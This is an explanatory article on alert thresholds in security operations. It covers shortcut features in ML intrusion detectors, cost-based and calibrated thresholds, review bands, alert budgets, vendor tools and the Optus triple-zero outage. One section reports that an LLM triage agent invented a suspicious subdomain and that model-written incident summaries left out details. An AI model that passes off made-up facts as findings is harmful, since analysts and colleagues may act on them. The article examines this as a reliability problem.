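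Another model, an intrusion detector, had an F1 score of 0.999 on its original dataset. It relied partly on a packet field that counts down as a packet passes through the network. This field indicated where a packet had started, and in that dataset the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. On traffic from a university campus, the average F1 score fell to 0.28, and the model detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The campus labels came from another detection tool, so some may be wrong, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

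These models are old, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that the few they could reproduce do not represent the whole field. But *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models pre-trained on raw traffic also take shortcuts. Some identify mobile apps by the timestamps in their packets, which fails when a device randomises or disables the timestamps. Internet addresses can be equally misleading, since they may predict the right answer on one network and be useless where addresses change.

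Their tool, BiasSeeker, looks for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. For each field in a packet, it calculates the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the field and the correct label:

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (*H* − *E*)

Here *I* is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, *E* is the value of *I* expected by chance, and *H* is the uncertainty in the field or the label, whichever is larger. A score near 0 means the field is no more informative about the label than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means each can be worked out exactly from the other.

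Good features and shortcuts both predict the label, so both can score highly. A person has to decide whether a field has a real connection with what the model is supposed to recognise. Wang and colleagues sort suspicious fields into three categories: those that leak the label because of the way the data was collected, those whose absolute values identify a particular machine or session, and those that reflect the network environment. For the second category, they replace absolute values with relative ones and check whether the AMI drops. For the third, they compare the field's distribution across datasets. Scoring fields one at a time may still miss a shortcut that appears only when a model combines two of them.

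An analyst with a queue of alerts can't do this work, which is the job of whoever builds or tests the detector. If the tool gives a reason for a score, the analyst can notice when that reason seems irrelevant. But showing reasons isn't enough. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier field study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, in which analysts made little use of an explainable-AI tool and were no more accurate with it.

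### Invented and missing facts

Language models can also write false statements that look like true ones. On one ticket about a tunnel, the agent that Banstola and colleagues built made up a subdomain and listed it as a suspicious indicator. The name fitted the pattern in the alert but appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst found out only by asking where the domain had come from. The agent also made two invalid tool calls, such as giving an internet address to a service that expects a domain name, but those produced visible errors.

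The researchers recorded only one such made-up indicator in 108 tickets. Even a rare error of this kind is worrying, because other people can act on it. If the analyst had filed the report, a colleague might later have blocked the domain or searched for it in other incidents.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a reader can check each statement in a report against its source but has to go back to the original records to notice that something is missing. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues used 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents to test LLMs on the last step of an investigation, summarising the findings for managers, auditors and lawyers. According to Banstola and colleagues' summary, reports that the models wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts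 and models worked together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

At the university SOC, analysts' willingness to use the agent seems to have depended on how easily they could verify its claims. At first it reported search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The analysts normally attached screenshots of their sources to their own reports, so the researchers changed the software to take a screenshot of the source page for each lookup. The language model handled only text, so it could not have produced the images itself.

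The screenshots first appeared on 28 May. Only three of the 108 tickets come from the roughly four weeks before that date, and the other 105 come from the nine weeks after it. The median similarity between draft and final report rose from 50% to 96.7%, but this comparison means very little with only three earlier tickets. The rise in use is stronger evidence that the screenshots helped, although the researchers were also improving other parts of the agent and analysts were getting used to it. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later reports, which suggests they valued them.

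A screenshot proves what a source displayed, which helps guard against invented facts, but not that the source is relevant. When the agent looked up the infostealer's hash, a screenshot of the result would have been genuine but would have described malware that nobody had found on the machine.

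## How is a decision threshold calculated?

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other without making the detector better at telling attacks from harmless events. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) ran two detectors on a public benchmark of labelled network traffic. Raising the threshold of a logistic regression from 0.5 to 0.7 resulted in 3,674 fewer false positives and 8,797 more missed attacks. The same change to a random forest resulted in 4,353 fewer false positives and only 109 more missed attacks.

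Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of each type of error. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false positive. On that assumption, the higher threshold raised the cost of the logistic regression's errors by a third and lowered the cost of the random forest's errors by about 1%.

### The cost rule

Suppose a monitoring tool can isolate the file server that contacted an unfamiliar country. If the server is healthy, isolating it costs 2,000 in lost work. If an attacker controls it and the tool does nothing, the attack costs 98,000 more than isolation would have. (These costs are invented, and the currency doesn't matter.)

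Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, cFP the cost of a false positive and cFN the cost of a false negative. Isolating the server costs (1 − *p*) × cFP on average, and leaving it alone costs *p* × cFN. Isolation is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × cFP < *p* × cFN

which rearranges to

*p* > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

In the example, the threshold is 2,000 / 100,000, or 2%. At that probability, 49 of every 50 isolated servers are healthy. Isolating those 49 costs 98,000, the same as the attack prevented by isolating the other one.

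*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan and notes that each record can have its own costs and therefore its own threshold. For instance, if wrongly isolating a hospital server cost 50,000, the tool should isolate it only once the probability reached about 34%.

### Why the score must be a probability

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who sees only a calibrated score can do no better than to treat it as the true probability.

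An anomaly score measures only how unusual an event is, so a score of 90 is not a 90% probability. An operator who read such scores as percentages would isolate a server whenever its score passed 2 out of 100.

The operator could instead estimate the probability from the outcomes of earlier alerts with similar scores, but that takes many investigations. If analysts had confirmed 12 attacks among 1,000 such alerts, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.1%. That range includes the 2% threshold, so even 1,000 investigations may not be enough to decide whether to isolate the server.

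Classifiers produce numbers that look like probabilities, but many are overconfident, meaning their outputs are too close to 0 or 1. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where a missed case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. A patient whose true probability is 40% should test positive, but an overconfident model gives 22.9% and the patient tests negative. This distortion, which cubes the odds, has a larger effect when the threshold is low. It would turn a true probability of 3% into about 0.003%, and the tool would leave the server connected.

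Two common methods correct such outputs using alerts whose outcomes are known. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never goes down, which is more flexible but usually needs more data. Calibration matters most near the thresholds in use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a score can be reliable at one threshold and badly wrong elsewhere.

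Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrated both of their detectors and applied the cost rule, which gives a threshold of 9.1% when a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false positive. Compared with the uncalibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286 for the logistic regression and from 27,400 to 77 for the random forest. False positives rose by about half, and total costs fell by 83% and 93%. They changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They also simulated the analysts, and attacks are far more common in the benchmark than on a live network. (An extra safety rule, to escalate any alert scored between 45% and 55%, could have had no effect, since all those alerts were already above 9.1%.)

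A probability calibrated on one mix of events can be badly wrong on another. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains how to move the threshold when the mix changes; correcting the probability has the same effect. Suppose a classifier was trained on alerts of which 18% were attacks, and now scores events of which 0.1% are attacks. The prior odds of an attack have fallen by a factor of about 219, so the classifier's odds should fall by the same factor. An output of 80%, or 4 to 1, becomes 1.8%, which is too low for isolation. This correction assumes that attacks and harmless events otherwise look the same as before.

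Calibration of fault detectors also suffers when the share of failures in the data changes. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, gives an example in which failures made up 75% of the calibration data but only 14% of one test set.

It is also possible to correct for the base rate twice. Youssef (2025), in *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions*, assumes that a missed intrusion costs ten times as much as a false alarm and that 1% of events are incidents, and arrives at a threshold of 0.91. The cost rule gives 0.09. His formula would suit a score calculated as if incidents and harmless events were equally common, but he applies it to a probability that already includes the base rate. (He corrected the preprint in August 2026, after an audit found that it misdescribed its own code.)

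An operator can choose a threshold without estimating probabilities by testing many thresholds on past alerts, adding up the losses from errors at each, and keeping the one with the lowest total. This method needs no calibration, but if the history contains only a handful of attacks, one or two of them may determine which threshold is chosen.

### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the tool can also send the alert to an analyst, whose time costs 50. If the analyst is always right, this is the only cost of review. Review is cheaper than closing the alert when 50 < *p* × 98,000, which means *p* is above about 0.05%. It is cheaper than isolation when 50 < (1 − *p*) × 2,000, which means *p* is below 97.5%. Review is the cheapest option for almost all values of *p* because 50 is small compared with the cost of either error.

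*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a simpler version of this band, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Each type of error has a loss of 1 and handing the decision to a person has a loss of *c*, so a person decides when the probability is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the band runs from 20% to 80%.

Real analysts make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless events. The average cost of a review now includes the analyst's time, the attacks the analyst dismisses and the healthy servers the analyst isolates:

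50 + *p* × 0.10 × 98,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 2,000 = 150 + 9,700*p*

Closing the alert costs 98,000*p*, so review is cheaper when 88,300*p* > 150, that is, when *p* is above about 0.17%. Isolation costs 2,000 − 2,000*p*, so review is cheaper when 11,700*p* < 1,850, that is, when *p* is below about 15.8%.

| Probability of attack | Close | Isolate | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
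| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 50 | 160 |
| 1% | 980 | 1,980 | 50 | 247 |
| 10% | 9,800 | 1,800 | 50 | 1,120 |
| 50% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 |

In the bottom row, the fallible reviewer dismisses one attack in every 20 alerts. Those dismissals alone cost 4,900 per alert, compared with 1,000 for isolating every server. When an attack is this likely, the reviewer's main effect is to let attacks through.

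For other values, let *R* be the cost of a review, *s* the share of attacks the reviewer catches and *w* the share of harmless events the reviewer wrongly confirms:

lower limit = (*R* + *w* × cFP) / (*s* × cFN + *w* × cFP)

upper limit = ((1 − *w*) × cFP − *R*) / ((1 − *s*) × cFN + (1 − *w*) × cFP)

These formulas assume that the reviewer is equally reliable at every probability. An analyst would probably dismiss fewer attacks when the evidence was strong, which would raise the upper limit. The formulas also leave out any damage an attacker does while the alert waits. If the delay allowed another 5,000 of damage, the upper limit would fall to about 28% even with a perfect reviewer.

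Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested rules of this kind for predicting which days a river would be warm enough to harm salmon. They set the loss at 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With the usual 50% threshold and no review, the loss was about 2.6 a day (calculated from the reductions they report). Lowering the threshold to reflect these losses reduced the daily figure to 0.60, still without review. Adding a perfect reviewer reduced it to 0.42 under the best policy, Chow's rule.

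With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, the study's own policy cost much more than the lower threshold alone, at 1.56 a day, even though it accounted for the reviewer's mistakes. This was partly because it still used the 50% threshold on days nobody reviewed. The reviewers were simulated, and river temperatures are easier to predict than attacks, but a SOC might likewise gain more from correcting a badly chosen threshold than from adding reviewers.

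Yu and colleagues also show that review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases reviewed. Their model was right on 93% of those cases, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy and one with 95% raised it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), which uses a mathematical model of a SOC, likewise finds that more review reduces both false alarms and detection.

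### How much the assumed costs matter

Multiplying all three costs by the same number leaves the thresholds unchanged, so an organisation needs to know only how the costs compare. Changing one cost by a factor of ten gives these results:

| Assumption | Threshold without review | Band, perfect reviewer | Band, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 2% | 0.05% to 97.5% | 0.17% to 15.8% |
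| Missed attack costs 9,800 | 16.9% | 0.51% to 97.5% | 1.7% to 64.2% |
| Missed attack costs 980,000 | 0.2% | 0.005% to 97.5% | 0.02% to 1.9% |
| Wrongful isolation costs 20,000 | 16.9% | 0.05% to 99.75% | 1.2% to 65.8% |
| Review costs 500 | 2% | 0.51% to 75% | 0.68% to 12.0% |

With a perfect reviewer, an alert with a probability between 0.51% and 75% goes to review on every line, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. With the fallible reviewer, all five bands overlap only between about 1.7% and 1.9%. For example, an alert with a probability of 10% goes to the analyst under the original costs, but the tool should isolate the server at once if a missed attack costs 980,000.

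Underestimating the cost of an attack is more expensive here than overestimating it. Suppose there is no review and the operator uses the 2% threshold. If an attack actually costs 9,800, isolating a server at a probability of 10% costs 820 more on average than leaving it alone. If an attack actually costs 980,000, leaving a server alone at a probability of 1% costs 7,820 more on average than isolating it.

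### When the band holds too many alerts

Suppose the fallible reviewer's band contains 400 alerts a day and the team can review 100. Yu and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost policy is to review the cases where review saves the most. The saving is the cost of the better automatic choice minus the cost of review. Reviewing an alert with a probability of 2% saves 1,960 − 344 = 1,616, the maximum for any alert. The saving is only 27 at 0.2% and 95 at 15%.

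If the hundredth alert on the ranked list saves 1,000, each review effectively costs 1,050, which is 50 for the analyst's time plus the 1,000 saving the team gives up on the next alert in line. Putting 1,050 into the formulas narrows the band to between 1.3% and 7.3%. If it still holds too many alerts, the effective cost rises further until the band fits, and at 1,666 it disappears.

A shortage of analysts therefore leads to more automatic decisions at both ends, including decisions to isolate servers that have a 92% chance of being healthy. Managers who find that unacceptable have probably assumed too low a cost for wrongful isolation, and should correct it before recalculating the band.

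The ranking also depends on whether the tool may isolate servers by itself. If it can't, the only alternative to review is to do nothing, so the saving from review keeps growing with the probability of an attack, and analysts should start with the most probable attacks. If the tool can isolate servers, it can handle the most probable attacks itself, and analysts are most useful near the 2% threshold. Ndichu and colleagues list two studies, from 2019 and 2020, on choosing and routing alerts when staff are limited, but both relied on simulations.

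### Starting from an alert budget

Teams that have no calibrated probabilities, or can't agree on costs, may still know how many alerts they can handle. Magonia's *Determining an Acceptable False Positive Rate for Your SOC*, a practitioner's blog post, calculates this number by dividing the analysts' available time by the average time per alert. Three analysts who each spend six hours a day on triage, at 12 minutes per alert, can handle 90 alerts a day. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, which writes a million log records a day, up to 20 of the 90 alerts would be real, leaving room for 70 false ones, or a false-positive rate of 0.007%.

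The post compares this with the false-positive rate at which analysts would still trust the alerts, and takes the lower of the two. Axelsson's site needs a rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alerts to be real, so as the rate rose, analysts would stop trusting the alerts before they ran out of time to review them. Published alert volumes are a poor substitute for a team's own count. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day, while the vendor surveys report thousands.

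Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, use the number of alerts wanted to set a threshold for thousands of detectors at once. They convert each score into a p-value, the probability, under that detector's model of normal traffic, of an event at least as unlikely as the one observed. If the model is right, no more than 1% of events will have a p-value of 1% or less, whatever the detector measures. The p-value threshold is therefore the number of alerts wanted divided by the number of events.

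They tested this on synthetic traffic with 1,246 internal addresses. Each address had one detector for the ports it used and another for the balance between outgoing and incoming data. These 2,492 detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, or about 4,650 a minute. A budget of one alert a minute gave a threshold of about 0.0002, and the system raised 0.64 alerts a minute. Thresholds of 0.003 and 0.02, which earlier studies had used, produced about 14 and 50 alerts a minute. The researchers also tried recalculating the threshold each minute from the previous minute's traffic, which produced 0.43 alerts a minute.

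The method needs scores with few ties. If many events share a score, moving the threshold adds all of them or none, so the operator can cap the number of alerts but not choose it exactly. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), 74,909 security events had only 503 distinct combinations of features, and events with the same combination received the same score. Every budget split a group of tied events for at least one model, so the researchers ranked whole groups instead.

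The events must also follow the model. Bridges and colleagues tested an existing detector on real traffic from a small office building. A threshold of 0.01 should have produced two alerts but produced more than 60. The model assumed a bell-shaped distribution, but extreme values were much more common than they would be in such a distribution. The detector had also discarded the most unusual 15% of the data before fitting the model. An operator who sees an alert count far above the alert budget can tell that the model no longer describes the network.

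A budget limits the number of alerts but doesn't ensure that they are useful. In the synthetic test, the fixed threshold flagged only 0.4% of the attack records, and the adjustable one flagged 0.2%. The system did better than these figures suggest, because the attack began with a crude port scan that set off nearly 50 alerts even with the adjustable threshold. A quieter attack might have produced none. Attackers can also exploit the adjustable threshold by flooding the network with extra events, which makes the threshold stricter during an attack. The researchers suggest a separate detector for sudden changes in the volume of events.

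### Thresholds for rare extremes

Some methods use only harmless events, which are plentiful. The simplest method is to score a large sample of them and set the threshold at the value that, say, one in 1,000 exceeds. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) uses this idea to convert raw scores to a scale with a fixed meaning. A converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. Operators can then keep their thresholds when a retrained model produces different raw scores.

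His test on card-fraud data shows how misleading raw scores can be. A raw score of 0.02 corresponded to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and lowering the rate to 0.01% required a raw score of 0.9993. An operator choosing between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would have been choosing within a small part of that range of false-positive rates. A converted score is still not the probability of an attack.

Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a lot of data. Berlin estimates the number of harmless samples needed as 4 / (*r*² × *f*), where *f* is the false-positive rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a relative error of 25% takes 64,000 samples. Measuring Axelsson's rate of 0.001% with a relative error of 50% takes 1.6 million, or about a day and a half of records at his site. Real logs would need to cover a longer period, because the formula treats the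 records as independent, but false positives tend to come in bursts.

Conformal methods compare each new score with scores from known harmless events and raise an alert if few enough of those are as extreme. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this guarantees a false-positive rate below a chosen limit for almost any detector. The limit still has to suit the workload. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives an example with a reading every 10 seconds and a false alarm about every three hours, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 0.1%.

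The standard guarantee assumes that the order of events doesn't matter, but network traffic at 9:01 resembles traffic at 9:00 more than traffic at midnight. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that a common conformal method still provides a weaker guarantee for many kinds of time-dependent data.

Another approach, extreme value theory, estimates how often values larger than almost anything in the sample will occur. Its peaks-over-threshold method, which *FourStat* (2026) attributes to work by Siffer and colleagues in 2017, first sets a preliminary limit *t* that only a few values exceed. It fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which they exceed it. If *N*ₜ of *N* values lie above *t*, the value that a new one should exceed with probability *q* is

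threshold = *t* + (σ / γ) × ((*qN* / *N*ₜ)^(−γ) − 1)

where σ describes the spread of the extreme values and γ how slowly they become rarer.

Suppose a base station's connection requests are counted every second for half an hour and exceed 100 in 36 of the 1,800 seconds. If σ is 10, γ is 0.1 and *q* is 0.1%, the threshold is about 135 requests a second. If *q* is 0.01%, the threshold rises to about 170, although 1,800 readings are too few to show directly what happens once in 10,000. At that same *q*, a γ of 0.3 would give a threshold of about 230, and 36 values are too few to measure γ precisely. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses the same method and notes that the method can in principle go beyond the sample, but it tests only rates of 1% and 0.1%.

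### Daily peaks

A fixed threshold works badly when normal traffic rises and falls during the day. In *Beyond Static Thresholds*, Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues (2025) studied signalling storms, in which attackers flood a mobile base station with connection requests they never complete, until other phones can't connect. Normal requests peak in the morning and evening. A threshold low enough for night traffic would cause false alarms at rush hour, and raising it to prevent them could mean missing a storm at night.

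Their detector keeps updating a peaks-over-threshold limit from the last few minutes of requests. It also monitors the share of requests that phones complete. This share is normally close to 1, so the detector needs a few hours of data to collect enough low values. It raises an alert only if both measurements are abnormal, and it excludes flagged values from later calculations. A second stage distinguishes attacks from legitimate surges, such as those during an emergency or a large public event.

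In tests, accuracy, precision and recall were all above 93%, and the average delay was 2.72 seconds. The background traffic came from a real operator, but the researchers simulated the attacks and surges, so the precision depends partly on how many attacks they added.

A threshold based on a window of a few minutes might also adjust to a storm that builds slowly. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks would avoid that, but it needs a longer history and may cause false alarms on public holidays. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) limits the threshold's change to 5% from one window to the next. It also fits the curve only when a window has at least 30 extreme values. Since it counts the top 2% of scores as extreme, each window needs about 1,500 scores.

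### Guesses, drift and attackers

Testing a range of costs for a missed attack shows whether the decision changes with that cost. This addresses the usual objection to the cost rule, that nobody knows what a missed attack costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir varied the ratio of the two costs from 5:1 to 20:1, which lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 4.8%, and report that the cost rule remained the cheapest option across that range. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a study of fraud alerts, tested cost ratios of one-fifth and five times the ratio it had assumed. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500 times the cost of a review. Their review policy cost slightly more than full automation when a miss cost as much as 5 reviews, and 19% less when it cost as much as 10.

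Such tests show where better information would be useful. If an alert's probability is 40%, isolation is the cheaper automatic choice at every cost in the table above, so the exact figures don't need to be settled. At 5%, the choice depends on them, so it may be worth asking the server's owner what an outage would cost.

Base rates also drift, and Magonia recommends repeating the calculation with an optimistic and a pessimistic number of intrusions. A team can check whether its probabilities still match outcomes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that signals when this match changes and estimates when the change began. The monitor needs outcomes, but a tool that automatically closes every alert below 0.17% collects none for those alerts unless someone investigates a sample.

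Attackers are the hardest problem because they respond to the threshold. Someone who learns which score triggers isolation can alter an attack until it scores lower, and past outcomes will then make that lower score look safer than it is. According to *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), earlier conformal methods that adapt to changing data don't model an attacker who controls the features that the detector measures. Varying the costs and base rate doesn't test for this. A more direct test is to modify known attacks and run them through the detector, as Jacobs and colleagues did with Heartbleed.

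## What can operators adjust in real tools?

Monitoring products offer practical settings, such as the value that counts as too high, how long a measurement must stay abnormal, and which machines to ignore. All of these settings trade false positives against missed events, including several that are not usually called thresholds. Few products have a setting for the cost of a missed attack or the probability at which to act.

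### Fixed limits and learned baselines

The simplest control is a fixed limit. In its *Anomaly detection* guide, the monitoring software company New Relic recommends fixed limits for disk space, response times promised in a contract, and services that are either up or down. For example, a disk that is 98% full needs attention even if it has been 97% full for months.

New Relic recommends a learned baseline for measurements that rise and fall with the working day or week. The software analyzes one to four weeks of data, predicts the next value and draws a band of acceptable values around it. The operator uses a slider to set the band's width in standard deviations of the prediction error. On a server whose processor normally runs at 50%, a narrow band might trigger an alert at 55% and a wide one at 70%.

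Operators would be mistaken to convert the slider's number into a probability. In one of New Relic's examples, the current setting is 7 standard deviations, and past data suggest that a value between 10 and 17 would fit better. If prediction errors followed a bell curve, a reading 7 deviations out would occur about once in 390 billion readings, and a wider band would be unnecessary. Extreme errors are much more common in practice, as Bridges and colleagues found on office traffic, so the operator has to choose the setting from the signal's history.

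The operator also chooses whether an alert fires when a metric rises, when it falls, or both. New Relic suggests alerting only on rises in the error rate and only on falls in throughput. This reduces noise, but an error count can also fall because requests have stopped reaching the server, so an alert that fires only on rising errors needs a second alert on traffic.

Dynatrace, a competitor, describes a similar choice of models in *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026). It points out that a fixed limit carries no risk of the baseline drifting past it. This matters when a slow fault or a patient intruder could change the tool's baseline.

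### How long, and how many alerts

Most tools can wait before raising an alert. If a New Relic operator sets the duration to five minutes, a two-minute spike doesn't trigger an alert, however high it goes. Dynatrace suggests starting with three abnormal readings within any five minutes, and by default closes a problem only after five normal readings in a row. Zabbix, open-source software for monitoring network equipment, lets an operator write one condition that opens a problem and another that closes it.

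Waiting for repeated high readings before alerting can remove many alerts. If 1% of one-minute readings exceed a limit by chance, alerting on each one produces about 14 alerts a day. If the readings were independent, three would exceed the limit within five minutes less than once in two months. In practice, high readings cluster, so the reduction is smaller. Waiting also delays alerts by at least three minutes and produces none for shorter events.

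For sparse security events, Dynatrace recommends counting over an hour. Its example rule runs once an hour and raises an alert if the logs contain more than 500 failed logins. An attacker who kept to 400 an hour could make 9,600 attempts a day without an alert. An attacker who made 900 attempts in ten minutes would also avoid an alert if half came before an hourly check and half after. A second rule with a lower hourly threshold, averaged over a longer period, would catch the first attacker, and overlapping windows would catch the second.

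Tools also group alerts. Dynatrace merges alerts about the same machine into one problem, so a full disk and a program that crashes as a result produce one notice. If an engineer has already decided that the full disk is harmless, they may pay little attention to a new alert that joins the same problem.

### When an AI verdict closes the alert

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on laptops and servers. Its Charlotte AI Detection Triage classifies each new alert from that software as a true or false positive, assigns it a priority and recommends an action. According to CrowdStrike (2025), customers decide when and how automated actions occur. They can use the output to isolate a machine, add a summary to a ticket, or route a case based on the risk and the machine involved.

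If a tool gives a confidence score with its verdicts, the operator should set separate thresholds for closing alerts and for responding to them, and check both against outcomes.

Some tools show only a label such as "high", and some vendors fix the threshold. The operator then can't change where the tool separates benign from malicious, but can still control what happens after a verdict. A SOC could send every verdict about a payroll server to a person, let the tool automatically close only the types of alert it has a good record on, or let it isolate laptops but not servers. It could also limit the tool to a few isolations an hour. These controls limit the damage from a wrong verdict but don't make the verdicts more accurate.

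CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte AI agreed with the triage decisions of Falcon Complete, its managed security service, more than 98% of the time. This figure measures agreement with one team. CrowdStrike developed the system with that team and trained it on millions of triage decisions. If the team habitually dismissed some kind of attack, a system that learned to do the same would still score well.

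The figure also leaves open which cases make up the other 2%. Suppose the team judged 300 of 10,000 alerts to be real, and the system disagreed with it on 200 (invented numbers):

| The 200 disagreements | Real alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Recall, if the team was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless alerts | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| Half of each | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| All real alerts | 200 | 0 | 33% |

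All three systems agree with the team on 98% of alerts, but a tool that closed every alert would agree on 97%. The first system wastes some of the analysts' time, while the third misses two thirds of attacks.

CrowdStrike's announcement gives neither the breakdown nor the share of alerts that were real. CrowdStrike does say that the tool saves the average customer more than 40 hours a week, assuming triage takes five minutes per alert. That implies at least 480 alerts a week, and two per cent of 480 is about ten. An analyst could easily recheck ten alerts a week, but once the tool is in use, there is no second verdict to identify them.

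An operator should therefore ask for the breakdown by alert type and measure the tool on local alerts, because the 98% figure dates from February 2025 and other organisations' alerts may not resemble those that Falcon Complete handles. The most direct check is to review a random sample of closed alerts. If analysts recheck 300 and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of closures are mistakes. Even 1% could mean four missed attacks a week at that volume, so a SOC that closes alerts automatically needs to keep sampling.

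### Exceptions are thresholds too

An exception stops a tool from raising alerts for a particular machine, account, rule or period. For the events it covers, it has the same effect as a threshold that no score can reach.

Suppose a company's authorised vulnerability scanner causes half of a rule's false alerts. If the operator excludes the scanner's address, false alerts fall by half and the displayed threshold stays at 75. But an intruder who takes over the scanner can now attack other machines without setting off the rule. If the rule used to catch 70% of attacks, and a tenth of the attacks it caught came through the scanner, its recall falls to 63%. Raising the threshold might have lowered recall as much, but the operator would have seen the displayed threshold change, whereas the only visible effect of the exclusion is fewer alerts.

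In Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, a signature either matches the traffic or doesn't, so the operator has no score to adjust. The operator can suppress a signature for one address or for all of them, or limit it to, say, one alert per source per minute. The scope of an exception matters a great deal because suppressing a signature everywhere amounts to deleting it, yet it stays on the list of active rules, and an auditor may assume it still produces alerts.

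Good exceptions remove only alerts that couldn't matter. For example, an operator can exclude machines that don't run ColdFusion from the ColdFusion rule that Teuwen and colleagues examined. Even that exception goes out of date when somebody installs ColdFusion on another server.

Dynatrace can create some exceptions automatically by muting anomalies that recur very regularly. This spares a team repeated notices about a known fault, but may also keep them from noticing if it gets worse. Dynatrace also advises operators to disable alerts that have stayed open for weeks with nobody working on them, after checking that the monitored service no longer exists. The check is needed because a long outage and a retired service can look identical in a monitoring tool.

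People also make exceptions informally, by agreeing that some alerts are expected. In September 2025, this contributed to the failure of emergency calls by many customers of Optus, one of Australia's largest telephone companies.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

The Optus case involved conventional network monitoring, not AI. During an outage of almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales made 605 calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero (000), and 455 failed. In *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*, James reports two deaths linked to the outage; earlier official statements had given three or four.

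Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, an experienced executive. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*, which reprints a trade newsletter's coverage of the review, describes the events. Optus had asked its contractor Nokia, which ran a network operations centre in Chennai, to upgrade a firewall at an exchange in South Australia. Such firewalls don't normally need to be isolated before an upgrade, and engineers had not isolated any of the previous six. This time an Optus engineer chose to isolate the equipment as a precaution, which meant diverting traffic first, but the instructions to Nokia didn't clearly say so. Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that left out the diversion, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review.

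Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked the gateway that carried the calls. Ordinary calls soon went through other gateways, but each emergency call needed a new registration, which most phones failed to complete. Eighty-four emergency calls got through by another path within Optus, and 66 through its competitors Telstra and TPG.

The first alert came within minutes, and Nokia attributed it to the planned work. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the work showed call failures rising, and the engineers missed this too. Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers told Optus they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and escalated none of the reports.

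At 1:31 pm the South Australian ambulance service contacted Optus, which then tested emergency calls itself. A draft Optus statement, in emails released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, instead attributes the alert to a customer who called at about 1:30 pm. Optus declared a major incident at 1:51 pm. At 2:20 pm it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

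The upgrade had caused the alerts, as the engineers thought, but they mistakenly treated this as a reason not to investigate. An unwritten exception for maintenance work is especially dangerous because it covers the period when a new fault is most likely.

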